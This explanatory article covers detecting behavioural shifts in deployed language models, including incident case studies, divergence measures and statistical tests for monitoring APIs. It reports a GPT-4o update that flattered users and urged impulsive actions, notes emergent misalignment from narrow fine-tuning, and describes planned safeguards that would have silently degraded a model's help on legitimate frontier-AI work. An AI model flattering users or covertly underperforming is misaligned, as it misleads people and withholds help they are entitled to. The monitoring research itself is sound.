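# Detecting behavioural shifts in deployed language models: output statistics and internal signals

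## What is a behavioural shift, and what can a monitor observe?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies offer these models through chat products and through programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send prompts and receive responses. After release, companies keep changing the models by retraining them, rewriting their standing instructions or moving them to different hardware. A behavioural shift is a change in how a deployed model tends to respond to the same prompts, beyond its normal variation from one run to the next. A closely related question is whether a model treats some groups of users differently from others at a single point in time.

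A monitor may be an engineer at the provider, a business customer or an outside auditor. All of them can read the model's text. Some can also read its internal signals, the numbers the network computes to produce that text. These signals sometimes differ between two versions of a model whose text looks alike.

### Documented shifts

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT product. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had enough evidence to act. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's text), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

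OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but several were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The favourable A/B result was weak evidence against it, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

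The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 had nothing to do with training. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company traced a month of complaints about its Claude models to three bugs in the machinery that serves them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It touched 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16%.
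- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a latent compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration altogether.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. The company says that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token need not spoil the final answer. It adds that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random inconsistency, and that with the compiler bug, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

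A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time caused by changes to the product rather than the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of responses. Several weeks of internal testing had measured no regression from that line. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one to test their effects on a broader set of evaluations, and found that this line caused a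 3% drop on one of them. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the same models through it during those weeks would not have detected these problems.

Outsiders have also recorded a shift that no company announced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who drift into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second language model played the user over 20 turns, and a date-stamped version of GPT-5 scored the replies for negative behaviours, such as escalation, and positive ones, such as pushback. The study compared its API tests from early October 2025 with a benchmark run from mid-August that used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones roughly tenfold in the model served as gpt-5-chat-latest. In October, under the same model name, positive behaviours outweighed negative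 ones by a similar order of magnitude.

The reversal is large, but it rests on 14 conversations per date, and its size depends on who scores them. Human graders gave the October conversations an average of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6 rather than ten. The best evidence for a real change is that GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates under the same procedure, which makes a drift in the procedure an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's stability also weakens the paper's conclusion that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught", since it was one of the two model names tested.

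Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as a pointer to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses. A customer who relies on such a name has accepted, knowingly or not, that the model will change from time to time.

### Models, behaviours and comparisons

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible response y, and the text a user sees is one draw from this output distribution. In a conversation, x includes everything said so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

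A behaviour can then be any score b(x, y) on a prompt and a response. For sycophancy, b might be 1 if a judge finds flattery in the response and 0 if not. The average level of the behaviour in deployment also depends on the prompt mix D(x), the distribution of requests that the model receives:

average score = Σ D(x) · p(y | x) · b(x, y), summed over all prompts x and responses y

The average in this formula can change when D, b or p changes, but only a change in p is a behavioural shift. If more people start asking for comments on their poems, the measured rate of flattery may rise even though the model has not changed. Replacing the judge may also change the rate. A version comparison therefore holds D and b fixed and compares p between dates or versions. The simplest way to do this is to repeat the same prompts with the same judge, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

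A cohort comparison holds the date fixed and compares the model's behaviour towards different groups of users. This is harder because the groups usually send different prompts and the provider may have given the model different instructions for each group. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case with both kinds of difference. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found the word concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word appeared nearly eighty times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. If the Nerdy share of traffic had doubled, the overall rate would have risen by about two-thirds without any change to the model.

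OpenAI nevertheless found a real change in the model. A training reward for the Nerdy style had favoured creature metaphors, and their use grew by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. A monitor that tracked only the overall word count could not have distinguished this spread from the popularity of the Nerdy personality.

Some differences between cohorts are deliberate. In June 2026 Anthropic announced, in its documentation for Claude Fable 5, safeguards that would make the model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than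 0.1% of organisations. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three such cases. The next day Willison reported that, after protests from researchers, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. For most users p had not changed, and comparing versions on everyday prompts would have shown no difference.

### What can change beneath one name

In the formula, p stands for a whole deployed system, including the network's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. GPT-4o's sycophancy came from new weights. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a smaller dataset, can change behaviour well beyond the subject of that dataset. The most striking example is emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples leads to broad misbehaviour.

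The other parts can change while the weights stay the same. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick remedy on that Sunday night, and a year later the length limit in Anthropic's system prompt did harm. Providers also choose the numerical precision with which computers store the network's numbers. Anthropic's compiler bug surfaced after engineers tried to fix a mismatch in which some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, and so gave different results for which token was most probable. Routing decides which server, or even which model, answers a request. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's plan to send sensitive conversations to a different model, though there is no sign that this also happens in the API. Hardware can also affect behaviour. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, and the stray Thai characters came from only one of them.

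There was no reason to expect a comparison of Sonnet 4's weight files from before and during August 2025 to show a difference. To find a fault that leaves the weights unchanged, a monitor has to test the running service through the same path that users take, because the path can greatly affect the results. When Kirgis and colleagues held the same conversations with GPT-4o through the chat website and the API, the negative score was 7.40 on the website and 12.70 in the API, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched.

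### Four levels of access

What a monitor can measure depends on how much of the system is open to inspection.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Every user | Scoring responses with a judge; comparing samples |
| Log probabilities | Customers of APIs that return them; anyone who runs the model | Comparing the model's preferences among tokens, including those it did not choose |
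| Activations | The provider; anyone who runs a model with published weights; auditors by agreement | Reading internal directions, probes and features |
| Weights | The provider; anyone who downloads published weights | Re-running an old version on new prompts; comparing versions internally |

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. Log probabilities carry more information than the text alone. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 70%, the model will still produce it most of the time, so a monitor that reads only text needs many samples to detect the change. A monitor that also has log probabilities can see the fall in one response. APIs that return log probabilities often do so for only a few of the most likely tokens.

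These levels of access do not correspond exactly to being inside or outside the provider. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can inspect all its weights but cannot see which precision or system prompt a hosting company uses to serve the same model. A provider's staff have the weights but may not be allowed to read the traffic. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to users' conversations, which the company lists among the reasons the bugs took so long to find.

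### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. A stack of layers then updates the list in turn, each adding information from the surrounding text. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A common way to find the direction for a trait, such as flattery, is to average the activations for responses that show it and subtract the average activation for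 responses that do not. Engineers can also add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model is writing, which pushes its behaviour towards the trait or away from it. Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods for the hidden safeguards in Fable 5.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation, for example whether the user's request is harmful. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and turns it into a probability. Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so each probe covers only the property that someone thought to label. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy in April 2025, and if the same people had chosen a set of probes, they might well have left out sycophancy there too.

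A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to represent each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, often many thousands. People then read the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it, using labels such as "legal language" or "praise". Because nobody chooses the features in advance, comparing two versions of a model can reveal a change in a feature that nobody was looking for. However, the sum only approximates the original activation, and some features are hard to describe clearly.

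### Run-to-run variation and the errors of a test

Two responses to the same prompt usually differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the system should always take the most likely token. Even then, the text may not be identical. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ.

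Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for a locally run Llama model, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was new. Small changes to the wording of the prompt raised the temperature-zero figures to 0.57 and 0.27, which is a good reason to keep prompts identical, character for character, when comparing versions. This is a small single-author study of two models, and its measure counts a harmless paraphrase as a new answer, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't establish how large it is elsewhere.

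Because of this variation, a difference between two samples is not enough to show a shift. It has to be compared with the differences an unchanged model produces. A null test measures these by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Repeating the null test many times gives the false alarm rate, which is the share of these comparisons that report a change. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a stated size.

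Suppose a judge finds flattery in 10% of a model's responses. A monitor collects 100 responses before an update and 100 after it, and raises an alarm if the two counts differ by nine or more. If the model's behaviour hasn't changed, chance will still trigger the alarm about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. If the update has raised the true rate of flattery to 15%, the expected gap is only five, and the monitor will raise an alarm in a little under a quarter of such comparisons. The absence of an alarm is therefore very little evidence that the rate is unchanged. With 1,000 responses on each side and an alarm at a gap of 27, the false alarm rate is still about 5%, but the chance of detecting the increase, called the test's power, rises to roughly 94%.

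Faults that affect a small part of the traffic are much harder to detect. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first. Even if every misrouted response failed, compared with 10% of the others, the overall failure rate would rise only from 10% to 10.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the same false alarm rate, a monitor would need about 28,000 responses in each sample. That number is enough only if each request has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. A monitor could learn little about the service as a whole from a thousand messages in one conversation, because they could all be sound or nearly all degraded.

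Null tests have to reproduce this kind of variation. Two samples taken a minute apart in one session will agree more closely than two taken on different days from different servers, so a threshold based on the first pair will produce false alarms on the second. Outsiders can seldom be certain that a model has stayed unchanged for the length of the test. As a stand-in, they can use an open-weight model on their own machine or a second commercial model that appears stable, as Kirgis and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Even if the model never changes, a monitor who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day should expect about 18 alarms a year.

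## What does a divergence between output distributions measure?

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate, whatever the cause. Counting flattering responses can reveal only a change in flattery, so a monitor who does not know which behaviour will change can use a divergence to compare the old and new output distributions as a whole.

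### Three divergences

Take a single prompt, and let p(i) and q(i) be the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to token i as the next token. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1. A value of 0.2 means that the largest gain in probability for any set of tokens is 20 percentage points.

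Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, over the tokens that the old version would write:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log₂ [p(i) / q(i)]

This divergence is measured in bits, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the old version sometimes writes a token that the new version never would.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each version with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

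JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit. It equals the average information that one randomly drawn word gives about which distribution the word came from (Shade and Altmann, 2023, *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*).

Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Certainly", and an update raises that share to 70% while all other openings shrink in proportion. The total variation distance is 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.126 bits in one direction and 0.119 in the other, and the JS divergence is 0.03 bits.

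The same formulas apply to whole responses, with i running over every text the model could write. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of its next-token divergences, each averaged over the texts the old version might have written up to that point. It therefore tends to grow with length, while the other two measures cannot exceed 1. A monitor averages over prompts to get a single figure for a model, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) does for KL. The figure therefore depends on the prompt mix as well as on the two models.

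### Rare changes and common ones

This averaging can make a serious change look tiny. Suppose an update completely changes a model's responses to one prompt in 1,000, perhaps those that mention a certain company, and leaves the rest unchanged. The JS divergence is at most 1 bit on the affected prompts and zero elsewhere, so the average is at most 0.001 bits. The extra "Certainly" is harmless but adds 0.03 bits on every prompt, so it looks thirty times larger by this measure and two hundred times larger by total variation. The hidden safeguards planned for Fable 5, which would have affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, could have contributed no more than 0.0003 bits.

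KL divergence has no upper bound, so a drastic change on a few prompts can dominate its average. If the new version gave the old responses a probability of only 2⁻³⁰⁰, the affected prompts would add about 0.3 bits to the average, more than twice the figure for "Certainly". This sensitivity helps only if the monitor sends one of those prompts. A random set of 100 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case all three divergences are exactly zero.

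### Estimates from log probabilities

Anyone with both sets of weights can run the two versions on the same prompt, read the full list of next-token probabilities from each, and compute any of the three divergences exactly. Whole responses are harder because there are infinitely many to sum over. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to sample responses from the old version, compute each response's probability under both versions, and average log₂ [p(y) / q(y)].

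This estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot and can be negative, which a true divergence never is. In the example above, each draw of "Certainly" contributes −0.49 bits and each draw of anything else contributes +0.74 bits. The true value is 0.126 bits, but with ten draws, about one estimate in six is negative.

Amini and colleagues' alternative also starts from sampled responses. At each position in the text, it computes the exact next-token divergence over the whole vocabulary, then adds these up. For a single opening word this gives 0.126 every time. In longer texts the estimate still varies, because the sampled words determine what comes next, but Amini and colleagues prove that it never varies more than the usual one. When they compared GPT-2, a small early language model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, their estimates were the most stable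 of those they tried. The method needs complete next-token distributions from both versions, so an API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens is not enough.

### Why small samples exaggerate the difference

A monitor who has only text must estimate the probabilities by counting. The KL estimate becomes infinite whenever a word appears in the first sample but not in the second. The JS estimate stays finite but tends to be too high, because two samples from the same source differ by chance and a divergence cannot be negative, so these differences do not cancel out. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) analyse this effect for word counts in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*.

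The size of the error follows from a standard result about entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the result: with r possible words and a large sample of n words, the estimated entropy is too low by about (r − 1)/2n nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). JS divergence is the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the mean of their separate entropies. Pooling two equal samples doubles n and halves the shortfall, so the JS estimate is too high by about (r − 1)/4n nats. For two samples of 10,000 words each from one unchanged model with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the estimate is about 0.036 bits too high, which is more than the real change in "Certainly".

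More data helps less than this formula suggests, because new rare words keep turning up as a sample of real text grows. If the frequency of the r-th most common word falls as 1/r², ten times as much text cuts the error only to about a third. Gerlach and colleagues found the same slow improvement with four entropy estimators, including one that corrects for the error.

Counting can fail completely for whole responses. Nicholson's small models gave a new text nearly every time at a temperature of 0.7. Two batches of 30 such answers from an unchanged model may have no text in common, in which case total variation and JS would both equal 1, their maximum.

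One remedy is to group responses before counting them. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, map differently worded answers with the same meaning to one standard outcome. They did this by hand for tasks such as classifying borrowers. They point out that the mapping then needs validation. A null test with the same sample sizes shows how much of a measured divergence is sampling error. Another remedy is to look only at the first token, which has far fewer possible values than a whole response.

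### Log Probability Tracking

The cheapest method for monitoring a live service uses that first token and its log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, where each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of these, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

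These numbers would make a perfect alarm if they stayed constant until the model changed, but they fluctuate. Temperature is not the cause, because the method reads the probabilities themselves and ignores which token the system draws. The fluctuations come from the rounding errors that can also change a model's text at temperature zero. When the researchers sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, each token's log probability moved around its average. Their method, Log Probability Tracking, compares those averages:

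1. Send the prompt "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities that come with it. Repeat this, for example ten times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For every token on any of the lists, average its log probability at each date. If a list omits the token, use the lowest value on that list, since the missing one cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
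5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and compute S again. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled S is at least as large as the real one.

This last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real grouping should give an S similar to those from shuffled dates. If only 1% of the shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, a change is the more likely explanation.

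S, which is not one of the three divergences, counts every listed token equally. If a token's probability doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, its natural log probability rises by 0.69, twice the rise for "Certainly", even though someone reading the text would almost never see that token.

### TinyChange and the live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change that a method can detect. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some copies on between 1 and 512 ordinary chat examples. In others, they added random noise to the weights or set a fraction of them to zero (pruning).

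They compared their method with two others. One tracks the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares sampled texts using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. AUROC here is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered copy gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself.

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
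|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so Log Probability Tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is clearer in cost than in overall accuracy. The gap in accuracy is wider for small changes. On pruned models, Model Equality Testing reached an AUROC of 0.9 when half the weights were removed, and the algebra questions reached it when one in 16 were removed. Log Probability Tracking reached it at about one in 1,000, the smallest fraction tested. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

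All three methods were poor at detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the original weights instead of training those weights directly. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Developers often train LoRA with much larger steps than the benchmark used, so their updates may be easier to detect.

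The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of these changes, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

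It is unknown how many of these alarms reflected real changes. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

An hourly probe is also poorly suited to intermittent faults. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a probe would have hit it about once every five days, and the average would hardly have changed. The length of the model's answers could also change without affecting the first token. Providers can obstruct the method too, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which raises the cost of each probe.

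### Detecting changes from text alone

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. For these endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). The method relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely output.

The network gives each possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have the same score and all others score far lower, each of the two has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update raises one of their scores by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 51.2%, and a monitor would need more than ten thousand samples to detect the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a monitor can detect the difference with a handful of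 samples.

A low temperature weakens the signal when one token is clearly ahead, because the model writes that token both before and after the update. For two tokens, the paper's formula for the strength of the signal reduces to p(1 − p)d²/T², where T is the temperature, p is the probability of one token, and d is how much the update changes the gap between the two tokens' scores. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the signal grows without limit as T approaches zero. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal falls to zero.

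Exact ties are common, although they should almost never happen. The researchers attribute this to the limited precision of the stored scores and to run-to-run variation in the computation. To find border inputs, they send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose first token varies. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. For each later check, they sample each of the five prompts three times, compute the total variation distance from the reference, and average it over the prompts.

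Small samples inflate this distance as well. If the reference is an even split between two tokens, three new samples can't split evenly, so an unchanged model gives an average distance of 0.25. A model that now outputs only one of the two tokens gives a distance of 0.5. That difference is large enough to be useful when the results from five prompts agree.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 for $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87. In a survey of 131 live endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. Two others could not be tested because they hide the model's reasoning before its answer, including the first token.

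The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its changelog, where it reported redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. None of the 37 earlier alarms was confirmed as well as this one, but replacing a model is one of the largest changes a provider could make.

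### How large is a given divergence?

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far apart known models are. They recorded the log probability each model gave to the same 10,000 passages. For two similar models, half the variance of the difference between their log probabilities approximates the KL divergence. They divided this estimate by the length of the text to get bits per byte, where a byte is about one English character.

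| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Versions 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Same small model trained from different random starting points | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after storing the weights in 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Before and after storing the weights in 4 bits | 0.49 (median) |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
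| Two models of any type | 2.2 (median) |

By this scale, a divergence of 0.1 is large for two neighbouring points in training and small for two unrelated models. The scale is less helpful for telling one kind of update from another. Developers usually fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, and quantize it (store its weights in fewer bits) to save money while keeping its behaviour. Yet the median divergence was almost the same for fine-tuning and quantization. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned and quantized models came from different sets, but someone who measured 0.4 bits per byte could not have told from that number whether a model had been fine-tuned or quantized.

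The individual log probabilities may reveal more about what caused a change. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization shifted the log probabilities of Llama 2 models in nearly the same direction, raising and lowering them for the same passages. The average similarity between these shifts was 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. A monitor who knew that pattern might recognise quantization, but would have no known pattern to compare with an unfamiliar change.

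Changing the prompt can also produce a divergence, even when the weights stay the same. Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, or repeated each prompt twice, and found that both edits systematically shifted the models' response probabilities. A provider may cause a similar shift by editing its system prompt.

None of these figures applies directly to first-token tests, because Kishino and colleagues measured divergence per byte over fixed passages of general text rather than the divergence of one opening word. They also did not test how the values change with subject matter.

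### Why a detected change may not matter

A divergence compares two output distributions without using the behaviour score b, which defines the responses that count as the behaviour. It can still limit how much the behaviour's rate could have changed. If the total variation distance between distributions of whole responses averages 0.01 over a set of prompts, the rate of any yes-or-no behaviour on those prompts can have changed by at most one percentage point. A large distance sets no useful limit, because the change may be entirely in wording. A first-token test sets no useful limit either, because two versions can have the same first-token distribution and differ afterwards.

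A detected change may be minor. In one of the 37 alarms, on an endpoint of the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. They say their method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure, and they recommend it as a cheap first check that prompts closer investigation. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that users can check their own applications.

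That closer investigation needs a standard for what counts as harm. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest listing the undesirable outcomes and adding up their probabilities, or assigning each outcome a loss and computing the expected loss. Other researchers look for signs of harm inside the model. *CANARY* (2026), for example, compares hidden-state signals after harmful and harmless fine-tuning. An output divergence doesn't even indicate whether behaviour got better or worse. If one update raises the share of harmful answers from 1% to 5% and another lowers it from 5% to 1%, with nothing else changed, the JS divergence is the same for both.

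## How do statistical tests on sampled text detect a change?

A statistical test is a rule for deciding when the difference between two samples is too large to be explained by chance. The tests in this section need only sampled text.

### Two samples and a permutation test

Let P and Q be a model's output distributions before and after an update. A monitor collects responses to the same prompts from each and tests the null hypothesis that P and Q are identical. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. If P instead comes from published weights that the monitor runs locally, the test checks whether a hosting company serves the model as its developer released it.

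The permutation test that Log Probability Tracking uses works with any measure of difference. The p-value is the share of shuffled groupings that give a value at least as large as the real grouping does. Raising an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, provided the date labels are interchangeable when the model has not changed.

For text, the measure has to compare responses that are seldom identical. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity score to any two texts. If y and y′ are independent responses from P, and z and z′ are independent responses from Q, then

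MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over random draws. If responses resemble others from their own version more than they resemble the other version's, the MMD is positive. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a monitor asks a model for a three-letter word. The old version answers "cat", "cat" and "car", and the new version answers "dog", "dog" and "dot". Let k be the number of positions at which two words have the same letter. The three pairs of old answers have k values of 3, 2 and 2, which average 7/3. The three pairs of new answers have the same values. Nine pairs combine an old answer with a new one. The two that pair "cat" with "dot" have k = 1 and the other seven have k = 0, so the average is 2/9. The estimated MMD is 7/3 + 7/3 − 2 × 2/9, or about 4.22.

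There are ten ways to divide these six words into two groups of three. The real division gives 4.22, the next highest gives 0.89, and the average over all ten is exactly zero. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10. No smaller value is possible with three answers on each side, even though the update has replaced every answer. Ten answers on each side allow more than 92,000 divisions, so the p-value can be much smaller.

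### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this measure to build a test for commercial APIs. Their kernel, which they relate to the Hamming distance, counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token. They also tried a kernel that counts only identical responses. This second kernel can in principle detect any difference between P and Q, but long responses rarely repeat, so small samples contain almost no matches.

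The Hamming kernel gives partial credit to responses that match at some positions, but the MMD computed with it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. It therefore misses changes in which tokens appear together. If a model answers "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half, and an update changes these to "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France", the MMD is zero. The kernel can also exaggerate a trivial edit, because an extra word at the start of a response shifts every later word by one position and destroys most of the matches.

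To measure the test's power, the researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. They drew an average of ten responses per prompt from the original model and from an altered copy, with up to 50 tokens in each. Some copies had quantized weights. Others added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text later. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but the results varied widely between models:

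| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test detected 8-bit weights no more often than it raised false alarms. Power also depends on the prompts and the sample size. In one set of tests, power against 8-bit weights was 11% with English snippets and 100% with French ones, a difference nobody could have predicted from the prompts alone. When the researchers compared Llama-3 8B's responses character by character, as an outsider often must, increasing the sample from ten to fifty responses per prompt raised power against 8-bit weights from 30% to 96%.

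Other changes were easier to detect. Replacing a model with one from a different family gave 100% power, as did lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 for all three models tested. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code was detected more than half the time after one pass through the data, even though the test prompts were still Wikipedia snippets.

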